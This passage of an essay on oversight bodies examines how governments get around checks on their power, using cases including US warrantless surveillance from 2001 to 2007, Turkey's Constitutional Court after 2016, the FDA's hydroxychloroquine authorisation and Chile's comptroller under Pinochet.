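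Both arguments are reasonable, and their weight depends on whom the body oversees. The FTC mostly regulates companies. A voter who dislikes its merger policy can sensibly hold the President responsible, and a president who can't change that policy has a fair complaint. But when an auditor reviews the President's own spending, the person who would answer for a lax audit also benefits from it. Voters would most likely depend on the auditor to learn about the misspending. And in an emergency, the next election may come long after the decision that an overseer should have stopped. Accountability to voters is therefore a good reason for presidential control over much ordinary regulation, but a poor one for control over those who check the President.

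Writing for the Supreme Court, Chief Justice Roberts left Congress free to create independent agencies that help it with its own work, and he contrasted powers to investigate and inform with the power to enforce the law in court. On that reasoning, Congress can still protect officials who report on the government from removal, but it will have much more trouble protecting those who can issue binding orders.

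### Staggered terms, outside appointers and deputies

Staggered terms make it slower to take over a board through ordinary appointments. If the seven Federal Reserve governors' fourteen-year terms are evenly spaced, one ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to end gets two appointments in a four-year term, and a majority of four only towards the end of eight years. Resignations speed this up. Cook first joined the board to finish the last two years of another governor's term.

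Staggered terms only work if members can't be dismissed. El Salvador's Supreme Court judges serve nine years, and the legislature renews a third of the court every three years, but Bukele's allies removed judges before their terms ended. Sotomayor made the same point about American commissions. A president who can dismiss members can cut short any fixed term, and can defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party.

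When outsiders appoint some members, no one person can choose the whole body. If a president had replaced all five of his directors at the Second Bank, he would still have controlled only a fifth of the votes. The Federal Reserve retains some of this design. The committee that sets interest rates has seven governors and five regional bank presidents, whom the President does not appoint. He would need all seven governors to win a vote without any regional president. But the board of governors approves the choice of regional presidents, so a captured majority of governors could eventually influence those seats too.

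Having outsiders appoint the members does not stop a ruler from closing the body. President Jackson could not control the Second Bank, so in 1832 he vetoed the extension of its charter. Outside appointment also does not protect a member whose seat depends on another job that the ruler controls. Fine's fellow inspectors general had chosen him, but he lost the seat when the President replaced him in his post at the Defense Department.

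Automatic succession by a deputy deals with that weakness. If the law names the deputy as the replacement, a ruler who dismisses the head gets someone who probably knows the open cases instead of a chosen loyalist. In 2022 Congress moved towards this by restricting acting inspectors general to people who already worked in an inspector general's office. The protection is weaker if the ruler can also dismiss deputies, because the ruler can keep doing so until someone agreeable is next in line. *Slaughter* has made it less certain how far the law protects officials at that level.

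Dismissals can also leave a body with too few members to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum rules, which set the number of members who must be present. Suppose a five-member board has three members from the president's party and needs four for a quorum. If the president fires the other two, the board can't do anything, including what the president wants. This deters the president from firing them when a decision needs the board's approval. But if a decision goes ahead unless the board objects, the quorum rule lets the president remove the veto by firing two people and leaving their seats vacant.

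## Taking decisions out of the body's reach

A ruler who can't replace the members of an oversight body, or doesn't want a fight over replacing them, can leave them in office and keep decisions from reaching them. Courts then have no dismissal to review. The imaginary Contracts Office lost its veto in practice this way after the earthquake.

A decision can escape review in four main ways:

- A constitution or statute excludes it, as with the exempt decrees that bypassed Chile's comptroller or the military systems that some AI laws leave out.
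- The government keeps it secret from the body.
- The body itself rules that it has no jurisdiction.
- The law provides a faster procedure with a lower standard, under which the body still decides but has less reason to refuse.

### Surveillance without the court, 2001 to 2007

Since 1978, US agencies have generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, to wiretap people inside the country for foreign intelligence. Under the original rules, a judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power (which could be a terrorist group) or its agent, and that the target was using the phone number or email address in question. In an emergency, the Attorney General could approve a wiretap first and get a judge's order afterwards, within 72 hours under the version of the law in force in 2007. After a declaration of war, the government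 could wiretap without an order for 15 days.

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked Michael Hayden, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether his agency could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority, and listed what would be useful and technically feasible with more authority. President George W. Bush authorised a programme based on the list. The fullest public account is the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the internal watchdogs of five agencies. The programme let the NSA intercept international communications without a court order if it had reason to believe one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected phone and internet records in bulk, which the government acknowledged only in 2013, in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's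 *DNI Announces the Declassification of the Existence of Collection Activities* (2013).

The President kept the programme secret and personally decided which officials outside its operations could know about it. Until January 2006, the only member of the surveillance court who knew was its presiding judge. At the Department of Justice, only one lawyer, John Yoo, assessed whether the programme was legal, and even his immediate superior did not know about the programme. Yoo wrote that the 1978 law could not restrict the President's power to conduct searches without a warrant to protect national security. He did not mention the 15-day wartime rule, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime, or the Supreme Court's leading case on presidential power in war.

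The authorisation expired about every 45 days, and each time the President renewed it, he declared that an extraordinary emergency continued. Intelligence officials supported the renewals with reports on the terrorist threat, which staff called the "scary memos". CIA lawyers checked the early memos and asked for more threat information if the case for renewal was not compelling. No CIA director refused to sign. The Inspectors General found that the later memos were properly prepared and that there was ample evidence of a threat. But the expiry date was a weak check, because the President who wanted the programme also decided whether to renew it.

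### The dispute of March 2004

Yoo left in 2003. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found that his memos misdescribed some of the programme's activities and could not justify them. The government still kept these activities, which were separate from the interception of al-Qaeda's communications, classified in 2009. Deputy Attorney General James Comey and Attorney General John Ashcroft agreed with Philbin and Goldsmith. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on 4 March 2004, leaving Comey in charge.

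The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Two days earlier, at the White House, Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would risk "thousands" of lives by refusing to certify it. Comey still would not certify it unless the White House changed the activities it covered. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the President's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get him to sign it. Comey was already there. By Comey's account, Ashcroft described his legal concerns, said that he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey.

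The President signed the document the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Department of Justice. The new version included a claim that the President's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. Mueller wrote in his that he would have to withdraw his agents from the programme. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March, and according to Comey he seemed not to have heard all of the department's concerns. On 16 March Gonzales still insisted that the President had settled the law for the whole executive branch. The next day, Bush modified some activities and ended others that the department considered unlawful.

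The department had no legal veto, because the law did not require the Attorney General to certify the programme. But Gonzales told the Inspectors General that the certification reassured the NSA and the private companies whose cooperation the programme needed. They and the FBI could enforce the department's refusal by withdrawing that cooperation. The threat of losing them, along with much of the department's leadership, probably explains why Bush gave way within a week.

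This success was limited. The officials who objected could do so only because the White House had told them about the secret programme, and Philbin had to persuade Cheney's lawyer to include Goldsmith. They objected to only part of the programme, and the NSA went on intercepting calls and emails without court orders for almost three more years.

### Returning to the court

*The New York Times* revealed the interceptions in December 2005. A federal judge in Detroit ruled them unconstitutional the following August, but an appeals court let them continue while the government appealed, according to PBS News Hour (2007). The government invoked the state secrets privilege in two other lawsuits, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Announces the Release of Additional Documents Related to Collection Activities*. The privilege lets the government withhold evidence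 whose disclosure would harm national security, so secrecy still obstructed review after the programme became public.

The programme came under the surveillance court in stages: bulk internet records in July 2004, bulk phone records in May 2006, and the content of communications in January 2007. In the January order, the judge made only a general finding about terrorists' use of communications and let the NSA choose which foreign phone numbers and email addresses to target.

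When the government applied to renew this arrangement, another judge, Roger Vinson, refused. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order and Memorandum Opinion*, issued on 3 April 2007, he held that the NSA would be making findings that the law assigned to judges. The government argued that it could lose vital intelligence while waiting for even the Attorney General's emergency approval. Vinson shared this concern but replied that Congress had accepted the risk in 1978, over some members' objections, and that only Congress could change the balance. He gave the government until 31 May to revise its application, so the surveillance did not stop immediately.

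The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2007) contains the compromise. Vinson reviewed the evidence for each number and address that the NSA already wanted to target. If the NSA discovered new ones that foreigners were using abroad, it could start surveillance immediately, but it had to send the court its evidence within 21 days, and the court could order it to stop. The authority lasted 90 days. The government submitted an application that Vinson was able to grant before it went to Congress, although Mroczkowski (2015) writes in a summary of the case that it was unwilling to comply with his reading of the law and turned to Congress instead.

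Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in 2008. Under these laws the court reviews the government's procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad instead of approving each target. The court had regained its veto over individual foreign targets only a few months before Congress removed it. The Inspectors General point out that the 2008 law gave the government broader authority over international communications than the President had claimed for the interceptions he acknowledged in 2005. The public could at least read the new exemption and vote against the legislators who passed it, which they couldn't do when the exemption was secret.

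### Turkey's Constitutional Court

Article 148 of Turkey's constitution bars challenges to emergency decrees before the Constitutional Court. But in 1991 a majority of the court held that its judges decide whether a decree really is an emergency decree. They would treat a decree as exempt only if it dealt with matters that the emergency made necessary, and applied only where and while the emergency existed. They would review any other decree as an ordinary one, whatever the government called it. A decree closing roads in the emergency region for a month would presumably have been exempt, but not one permanently changing how universities across the country choose their rectors.

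After the failed coup of July 2016, the main opposition party challenged parts of two emergency decrees, arguing that they went beyond what the emergency required because they reorganised institutions and changed ordinary laws permanently. One of the decrees had closed 45 newspapers and 16 television channels, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. On 12 October the court abandoned its earlier test and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

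The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release Concerning the Decisions on the Decree Laws* (2016) explains that applying the test required judges to examine what a decree contained, which the court considered a form of the review that Article 148 forbids. The court cited one of its own reversals as an example. In 1991, it accepted a rule against lawsuits over regional governors' emergency actions as a genuine emergency measure, and therefore exempt from review. In 2003, it annulled an identical rule, holding that the rule could not be an emergency measure because it conflicted with the constitution. The ban on review has no meaning if unconstitutional content is enough to make a decree reviewable.

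This objection works well against the 2003 ruling, which was circular, but less well against the test itself. A judge can tell whether a rule ends with the emergency without deciding whether it violates anyone's rights, and the court could have kept that part of the test. Instead, it noted that the cabinet had met under the President during a declared emergency, published the decrees and sent them to parliament, all of which a government can do with a decree on any subject.

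The judges may also have been afraid. On 4 August 2016, just over two months before the ruling, the court had dismissed two of its own members, a decision examined in the law journal article *Firing Bench-mates*. It is impossible to tell from the ruling how much fear influenced the judges, since a judge could sincerely hold the court's reading of Article 148. In the subtitle of *Judicial Control of Decree-Laws in Emergency Regimes*, the constitutional lawyer Selin Esen asks whether the ruling was an attempt at self-destruction.

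The court could still review a decree's provisions once parliament had adopted them as law, and it later began to hear such cases, according to Cumhuriyet's *Constitutional Court top judge Arslan*. It also took a more protective approach to complaints from individuals, as one of its justices writes in *The Turkish Constitutional Court During the State of Emergency* (2023). But both kinds of review came after the decrees had taken effect, and a newspaper that wins its case after two years of closure may have no staff or readers left. The government extended the emergency seven times, until July 2018 (Ulgen Adadag, *L'état d'urgence et la Cour Constitutionnelle Turque*, 2019). By then, a constitutional overhaul had replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

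A court's ruling that it lacks jurisdiction is especially useful to a ruler, because the government can then act without defying the court and can tell critics that it is obeying the country's highest constitutional authority.

### Hydroxychloroquine

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the agency has a binding veto. In a declared health emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved use under a lower standard. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The agency must consider data from proper clinical trials, but only "if available".

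On 28 March 2020 the FDA used this procedure to authorize hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, as treatments for Covid-19. Another federal body, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), made the request, and the FDA granted it the same day. The FDA's *Request for Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) covered only supplies from the national stockpile. Doctors could give the drugs to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not take part in a trial.

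The evidence was thin. The FDA's later review (2020) lists laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a nonrandomized French survey of 20 patients. President Trump had championed the drugs "despite scant evidence", according to a Politico article quoted in Health Law Daily's *FDA Issues EUA For Hydroxychloroquine, Chloroquine For Coronavirus Treatment* (2020). The decision drew harsh criticism that the agency had put politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

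The FDA did have reasons unrelated to the President. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects well from decades of use. Many were already prescribing them for Covid-19, which made it harder to supply trials and patients with other illnesses. Hydroxychloroquine was already approved for malaria, lupus and arthritis, so a refusal would not have stopped doctors from prescribing it. The agency's documents do not establish whether political pressure affected the decision.

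By June there was much better evidence. A large randomised trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, time in hospital or the need for ventilators. FDA pharmacologists calculated that the authorised doses were probably too low to act against the virus, and that doses high enough to do so would be toxic. Reports of serious heart problems also continued. On 15 June, 79 days after the authorisation, BARDA asked the FDA to revoke it, and the FDA did so that day.

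### When a refusal costs lives

Hydroxychloroquine did not work, but the next drug might, and people could die while a regulator waits for full proof. This is a serious objection to any veto that never yields in a crisis. Suppose hospitals admit 10,000 patients a week and a new drug has a 30 percent chance of working. The drug would save 200 of them each week if it works, and its side effects would kill 50 a week if it doesn't. A trial will settle the question in ten weeks.

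Giving everyone the drug during those ten weeks would save 2,000 lives if it works and cause 500 deaths if it doesn't. The expected result is 0.3 × 2,000 − 0.7 × 500, or 250 lives saved. A regulator that refuses because the drug will probably fail would be making a mistake, even though it would probably be right about the drug.

But early use can also delay the evidence. If patients can get the drug without joining the trial, fewer may volunteer, and the trial might take twenty weeks instead of ten. A harmful drug would then stay in use for twice as long and kill 1,000 people. The expected result becomes 0.3 × 2,000 − 0.7 × 1,000, a loss of 100 lives. The FDA restricted early use to patients who could not join a trial, which was a sensible response if hospitals followed the restriction.

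The calculation also depends on honest estimates, which are hard to get when the government keeps the facts secret. Bush told Comey that the surveillance programme "saves lives". According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015), FBI lawyers later examined a sample of the leads it had produced from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution. They found no useful leads from the wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006. Mueller said he would not dismiss a programme for its low hit rate, which is fair, since one lead could prevent an attack. The Inspectors General concluded that the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. That is much weaker than Cheney's warning about thousands of lives, which hardly anyone outside the White House and the intelligence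 agencies could check in 2004.

### A faster procedure with the same decider

One reply to the objection is that an emergency procedure should make the oversight body decide faster but still leave the veto decision to that body. The procedure would also require published reasons and expire after a fixed time.

The hydroxychloroquine authorisation partly fits this description. The FDA made the decision, and the government announced it, citing laboratory studies and "anecdotal reports", so outside scientists could see how little evidence there was. The authorisation ended because the agency revoked it, not because it reached an expiry date. The agency's scientists kept reviewing the evidence and corrected the mistake in less than three months. The surveillance programme had an expiry date but no independent body to decide on it, and it lasted more than five years. An expiry date therefore seems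 to matter less than who controls the renewal.

Still, none of these features prevented the weak decision in March. Almost any familiar drug that acts on a virus in the laboratory "may be effective", so that standard gave the FDA little ground to refuse a request the President favoured.

The FDA handled vaccines differently under the same emergency law. In October 2020 it told manufacturers that it expected them to follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months after their last dose. Trump complained publicly that this would make it harder to get a vaccine before the November election. The agency kept the requirement and authorised the first vaccine in December.

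The most important difference was probably timing. The FDA announced what evidence it wanted from vaccine makers before any of them had applied, so everyone could have seen it lower the standard if it had then accepted less. In March it had made no such public commitment, and it received and granted the hydroxychloroquine request within a day. The applicants also differed. Vaccine makers were already running large trials that would soon produce the missing data, while the hydroxychloroquine request came from inside the government and relied on small studies by others.

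The medical risks also justified more caution about vaccines than about hydroxychloroquine. That drug was for hospital patients who had no approved treatment and whose doctors could watch them for side effects. A vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, and doctors can't withdraw a dose once they have given it. Waiting also did relatively little harm, because the large trials did not report results until November. Better procedure therefore doesn't fully explain the FDA's firmness in October. But a regulator can copy the advance commitment in any field where it can predict what kind of request an emergency will bring.

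Vinson's order of May 2007 was another way to let the executive act quickly while keeping a veto. The NSA could begin surveillance of new foreign targets on its own, but a judge would see the evidence within three weeks and could stop it. The court's reasons stayed secret for years, which is hard to avoid with wiretaps, so the judge had to provide the scrutiny that the public could not. The arrangement was tolerable because a wrong decision would expose someone to only a few weeks of unjustified surveillance. It would be a poor model for decisions that can do most of their damage before a judge sees them, such as closing a newspaper or vaccinating a whole population.

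## An audit office with a veto under military rule: Chile, 1973 to 1990

Chile's comptroller general could stop a presidential decree before it took effect, and the office still had that power when sixteen and a half years of military rule ended in 1990. During those years, however, exemptions, budget cuts and a change of comptroller removed most of the office's practical ability to block decrees. Héctor Humeres, comptroller when the military took over, gave up much of this power himself and later tried to use what was left against General Augusto Pinochet.

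### Approval before a decree takes effect

The Contraloría General de la República, founded in 1927, audits public money and checks the legality of what the executive does. Ministries send it their decrees and resolutions before publication. Its lawyers either approve them, a step called *toma de razón*, or return them with legal objections, and an act cannot take effect without approval. A president who disagreed could override the comptroller with a new decree signed by every minister. The override weakened the veto, but it also forced the whole cabinet to put its name to an act the comptroller considered illegal.

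The office gradually became more independent of the president, according to the law professor Jiménez (2023) in *La transformación en el guardián de la legalidad administrativa*. In 1932, presidents lost the power to dismiss the comptroller. A constitutional amendment in 1943 ended the override for spending decrees, and from 1950 the Senate had to approve each new comptroller.

Congress could also punish a comptroller for being too lenient. In 1945 the Senate removed Agustín Vigorena by 23 votes to 21, mainly because he had approved economic decrees that his accusers thought illegal. Vigorena objected that if comptrollers could lose their posts over a legal interpretation, they would have to find out what the majority in Congress thought before each ruling. He remains the only comptroller whom Congress has impeached and removed.

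By 1959 the office was handling 221,325 acts a year, up from 178,451 two years earlier. Congress responded in 1962 by letting the comptroller exempt acts he considered "non-essential", such as leave and holidays. He had to give reasons, provide a substitute check and report each exemption to the Chamber of Deputies.

The office had its most serious political conflicts under Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970. It rejected many of the decrees his government used to take control of companies, and Allende repeatedly had to override it. His opponents praised the comptroller for defending the law, while his supporters accused the office of using legal review to discredit the government. The officers who overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 therefore had good reason to see the comptroller as an ally.

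### Registering decrees "for history"

Two days after the coup, Humeres visited the new junta, made up of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police, with Pinochet, the army commander, as president. He offered the junta two ways to handle its decree-laws, the decrees with which it legislated. He could review them as usual, which would be slower and might oblige him to return some that the junta had written in haste, or he could register them "for history", without judging them. The junta chose the second option "for now". *La génesis de la Constitución de 1980* (Cristi, 1998) reproduces the secret minutes.

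Jiménez (2021) recounts in *La posición de la Contraloría General de la República durante la dictadura* that the suspension lasted from September to December 1973. In those months the junta laid the legal foundations of its rule without any review. The minutes record no threat or demand, and Humeres made the offer during a courtesy call, but the junta had just bombed the presidential palace.

Cristi calls the arrangement a blank cheque and thinks the office formally ceased to exist at that moment. This seems too strong, because on 24 September Humeres came back to suggest reviewing the decrees in which the junta had no direct part, and the office later returned thousands of acts to ministries.

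The junta increased the office's power over lower officials. It gave the comptroller, Humeres, full access to government information and authority over state companies, hoping he would find illegality in how Allende's government had run them. He found waste but not the crimes the junta expected. Humeres also lent his staff to ministries and to the junta's legislative committees. Mónica Madariaga, a senior lawyer in the office who later admitted she had favoured a coup while working there, became Pinochet's chief legal adviser and then his justice minister.

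### Resolution 1.100

Humeres then extended the use of the 1962 exemption power well beyond routine matters such as holidays. His Resolution 1.100 listed the matters that still needed approval and exempted the rest. The exempt matters included arrests, confiscations and expulsions from the country on grounds of national security, which were now legally classed as "non-essential".

Sources disagree about when Humeres issued resolution 1.100. Jiménez gives 10 November 1974. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Third Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, from 1977, gives 10 November 1973, but it also reproduces a letter from the Chilean government that gives 8 November 1973. The earlier year is more likely, because the government enclosed copies of "resolution 1.100 of 1973" with that letter. If he issued it in 1973, Humeres exempted the security measures while the general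 suspension was still in force, and they stayed exempt when normal review resumed.

Under Article 8 of the resolution, all decrees signed by the junta or its president still had to go to the comptroller. But Article 9 allowed any exemption made by law, and the junta made the laws. The junta could also delegate its authority to ministers, whose decisions might then not need review under Article 8. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded that "the exception has become the rule".

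In 1975 a Chilean human rights group, the Committee of Cooperation for Peace, asked Humeres to withdraw the resolution. It argued that personal liberty, property and the right to remain in the country could hardly be non-essential when the constitution protected them. Humeres did not act until July 1977, when his Resolution 600 restored review of several kinds of measures, including detentions under emergency powers, national security expulsions and loss of nationality. Before 1973 the Chamber of Deputies could have questioned such exemptions, and Congress could have impeached the comptroller, as it did Vigorena, but the junta had closed Congress in its first days.

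### Cutting the comptroller's budget

A 1959 law guaranteed the office at least 0.39 percent of planned spending in the national budget. The junta weakened this guarantee in November 1974 and ended it with another amendment in 1975. In late 1977 the government decided to cut the office's 1978 budget by 17 percent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the government had planned to spend 100 billion pesos. The guarantee would have entitled the office to at least 390 million. If the office had been due exactly that amount, a 17 percent cut with total spending unchanged would have left it with about 324 million, 66 million below the legal minimum. Without the guarantee, the government could have made the same cut as an ordinary budget decision.

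Jiménez presents the loss of the guarantee as part of the regime's hostility to the office in the late 1970s. The dates fit this account poorly, because 1974 and 1975 fall within what he describes as a period of collaboration. The junta may have removed the guarantee for some other reason and only later found its absence convenient.

Signs of friction had also appeared early, in 1974, when Pinochet wanted to receive the comptroller's objections privately and Humeres refused. That September, Pinochet's legal adviser told the junta that she had discussed with Humeres a draft decree-law that conflicted with the constitution. She had argued that the junta could change the constitution just by passing such a decree-law. Humeres had replied that he would not accept it unless the text expressly stated the change. Admiral José Toribio Merino, the navy commander, told his colleagues that the comptroller's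 office was completely right.

The conflict became public in 1977. The office found that the treasurer of Santiago province had exceeded his powers in settling the tax debts of wealthy people, costing the state about $7 million. He spent three months in prison. Newspapers that supported the regime printed letters attacking Humeres, and one editor called the office a "giant octopus" that paralysed decisions. Pinochet's economic advisers wanted to sell state companies and reduce regulation, and many of the regime's supporters saw the office as a relic of the interventionist state.

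On 5 December Humeres announced that he would retire on 1 January. The press reported that he had told senior staff the budget cut was his reason. In an interview later that month he said that he was not tired and was fit to go on working. No one had dismissed him, so his protection against removal was still formally intact.

### The refusal of 28 December 1977

That December the United Nations General Assembly condemned Chile's human rights record. On 21 December Pinochet announced a national vote, to take place on 4 January, in which Chileans would support him against this foreign "aggression" and affirm the legitimacy of his government. He sent the decree to the comptroller on 27 December. Humeres returned it the next day with four objections:

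- The constitution allowed plebiscites only in certain cases, and this was not one of them.
- The executive could not call a vote on the legitimacy of the government without the junta's approval.
- The decree illegally made voting compulsory.
- Nobody had authorised the spending.

The press tried to present this as routine. The office had received 163,277 acts that year and returned almost 9 percent of them. Humeres had chosen the milder of two procedures, returning the decree for reconsideration instead of formally rejecting it. Officials often used such returns to negotiate over wording. But few of the other returns could have hurt Pinochet as much. The number of refusals in a year is a poor measure of how much a veto matters, as it was for the imaginary Contracts Office.

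By 29 December the press was naming Pinochet's labour minister, Sergio Fernández, as the new comptroller. Such appointments had required the Senate's approval since 1950, but there was no longer a Senate. On 2 January the government asked Fernández to reconsider the refusal, and newspapers reported his approval the next day. The refusal had lasted less than a week, and the vote took place on 4 January as planned.

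Pinochet won with 75.04 percent, according to the Government of Chile's *Observaciones del Gobierno de Chile al informe del Grupo de Trabajo Ad-Hoc* (1978), a reply to a critical UN report. Jiménez considers the vote plainly irregular, citing the state of the electoral registers and the limits on political activity and free speech.

The reply called it a lie that the government had forced Humeres out over the referendum, since he had announced his retirement sixteen days before Pinochet announced the vote. This fairly answers the charge that he lost his post only because of his refusal. But Jiménez reports that Pinochet's advisers rushed the retirement through so they could appoint a comptroller who would approve the decree. The budget cut seems to have led to the vacancy, and the referendum determined how quickly Pinochet filled it and whom he chose.

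The government also said it had accepted Humeres's objections and corrected the decree. Jiménez doubts this, because even the pro-government press reported that the two versions were identical. The newspaper headline he cites refers only to the recitals, the opening paragraphs that give a decree's reasons, so the government may have changed some of the rules that followed. But it could not have met the objection about the junta's consent by rewording the decree, because two of the junta's members opposed the vote.

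Fernández was comptroller for about four months. He issued a resolution that again exempted emergency detentions and security expulsions from review, undoing much of what Humeres had restored the previous July. The Press' *Cabinet change in Santiago* (1978) reported that he became interior minister in April 1978, the first civilian in that post since the coup. Pinochet then appointed Osvaldo Iturriaga, a reserved official from inside the office who was politically close to the government.

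### Decrees, laws and the unanimity rule

Humeres's refusal mattered because of rules the junta had adopted in 1974 and 1975. Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* explains that these rules gave Pinochet the presidency but left legislation to the junta, which could act only unanimously. Pinochet could issue a decree alone, but to pass a law he needed the navy, air force and police commanders all to agree.

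The comptroller decided which of these two procedures Pinochet had to use. Suppose Pinochet wants to do something that no existing law allows. A compliant comptroller approves his decree, and the other commanders' objections make no difference. A strict comptroller tells him to get a law, which gives each commander a veto. If all four agree, they pass the law, and the comptroller's refusal has only delayed them a little.

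Humeres knew that the junta would not agree on the referendum. By refusing to approve the decree, he effectively gave the two dissenting commanders the power to stop the referendum. They lost that power when Fernández approved the decree.

Pinochet might have tried to override Humeres with the signatures of his ministers, but one of the objections concerned spending, and presidents had been unable to override spending objections since 1943. An override would also have embarrassed the government, because the vote was meant to show that it was legitimate. Replacing the comptroller got the decree legally approved without an override.

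### Barros and Jiménez on the comptroller

Barros argues that the regime was never simply a one-man dictatorship. The junta's unanimity rule kept Pinochet from dominating the legal system, and the comptroller helped enforce it by ensuring that decrees stayed within the laws the junta had passed. Barros does not claim that this protected the public. He writes that before the 1980 constitution, no institution could restrain the commanders when they agreed.

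He also thinks the comptroller constrained the government more than the courts did. A judge could act only if somebody brought a case, while ministries had to submit their decrees to the comptroller automatically. The office examined hundreds of thousands of acts under military rule and sent back thousands each year, and Pinochet never used the override. Government lawyers worried about the objections the office was likely to raise.

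Jiménez finds this picture far too favourable. He argues that Barros plays down the exempted subjects and overlooks how closely the office worked with the military in the regime's first months. He divides the period Barros treats as continuous supervision into three phases: collaboration after the coup, conflict that peaked in 1977, and timidity under Iturriaga. He attributes the timidity to the need to survive and to Iturriaga's personality and political sympathies.

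The evidence that Pinochet never used the override only weakly supports Barros, because a president rarely needs to override a comptroller who has exempted arrests and expulsions, or whom he can replace. The referendum is a more serious problem for Barros. The comptroller refused, two commanders were opposed and the unanimity rule was in force, so Barros's mechanism should have stopped Pinochet. It failed because Pinochet could choose the next comptroller without the other commanders' votes.

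Still, Pinochet went to some trouble to obtain a comptroller's signature before holding the vote, which suggests that acting without one would have hurt his standing with officials, other officers or foreign governments. Barros is probably right about ordinary administration, where the office could make ministries follow the law on pensions or contracts. Jiménez's account is better on repression and on decisions that Pinochet cared about personally. But the periods Jiménez describes are less clear-cut than he suggests, since Humeres was already resisting Pinochet in 1974.

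### The constitution of 1980

While Humeres was losing his fight, a commission of lawyers was drafting a new constitution. Most of its influential members wanted a weaker comptroller. They thought the president should prevail when the two disagreed, because a comptroller could break the law as easily as a president. Raúl Bertelsen, a constitutional law professor, even suggested replacing the office with an ombudsman who would monitor the administration for Congress. Jaime Guzmán, a close adviser to Pinochet, wanted to give the president more influence over the comptroller's appointment and removal.

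The final text of the constitution nevertheless strengthened the office. It gave the comptroller a separate chapter and, for the first time, protected the power to review the legality of decrees. If the comptroller objected that a decree was unconstitutional, the president could no longer override the objection and had to take the dispute to a Constitutional Tribunal. The office's legal position was therefore stronger than it had ever been under Iturriaga, who avoided open clashes with the government.

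Pinochet put the constitution to a plebiscite in 1980. Voters gave a single yes or no to the text, the transitional rules for the following years and his continuation as head of state. He held the vote without electoral registers, although in 1978 he had declined to call his referendum a plebiscite on the ground that a plebiscite required registers and an electoral law.

### The Constitutional Tribunal and the vote of 1988

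The junta had closed Chile's first Constitutional Tribunal in September 1973. The new tribunal had to review the organic laws, which filled in the details of the constitution, before they took effect. Its veto therefore applied to the whole junta, whereas the comptroller had mainly checked the executive. The junta had also given up its freedom to change the constitution by itself, according to Barros, so the commanders could no longer respond to an adverse ruling by quickly rewriting the text.

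The constitution provided for another plebiscite near the end of the decade, in which voters would accept or reject the commanders' candidate for the next presidential term. In 1985 the tribunal reviewed a bill on the electoral court, the body that certifies results. The bill would have started the court's work only with the later elections for Congress, leaving the plebiscite without independent supervision. The tribunal ruled that the court must be operating in time for the plebiscite. The junta complied, and laws on electoral registers and voting followed.

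The tribunal's veto was much more durable than Humeres's. Several institutions, including the Supreme Court, chose the tribunal's members, so Pinochet could not change its majority by filling one vacancy. The tribunal also ruled three years before the vote, while Humeres had one week and was about to retire. Barros attributes the junta's self-restraint mainly to the division of power among the commanders, but the commanders may also have complied because they expected their candidate to win.

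Pinochet was the candidate, and he lost the vote on 5 October 1988. Civilian government returned in March 1990, after 54 constitutional reforms in 1989. Chia (2024), in *Authoritarian constitutionalism, judicial capture, or the ambivalence of modern law*, argues that the tribunal has since done much to preserve Pinochet's constitutional model by striking down social and economic reforms. Elected politicians had a large part in choosing the judges who made these rulings, so it is hard to attribute the rulings entirely to capture by the old regime.

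The comptroller's office is a clearer case of a departing ruler's appointee outlasting him. Iturriaga stayed until March 1997, seven years into democratic rule. According to Jiménez, even the regime's opponents came to favour him because he was docile and seemed close to retirement, whereas a younger, more authoritarian comptroller could have stayed throughout the 1990s.

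## Constitutional protection and its limits

Chile's junta could end the comptroller's guaranteed share of the budget by decree because the guarantee was only an ordinary law. Constitutions can make such changes harder, and a few protect an oversight body specifically during an emergency. These protections help most against a government that wants to change the rules but lacks the votes, and much less against one that has them. They also shield an oversight body that has been captured.

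### Thresholds, unamendable clauses and bans on amendment

The most common form of entrenchment is a higher threshold for amendments. Germany requires two-thirds of each chamber of parliament. South Africa requires two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces to change its bill of rights.

Parties can reach a two-thirds threshold counted in seats with less than half the vote. In Hungary's 2014 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 45 percent of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. They could then amend the constitution without votes from any other party. A second chamber or a requirement for regional consent makes such control less likely, because one good election result may not be enough.

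Some constitutions bar any majority from amending certain clauses. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. A constitutional court normally enforces such a clause, which gives a ruler one more reason to take over the court first.

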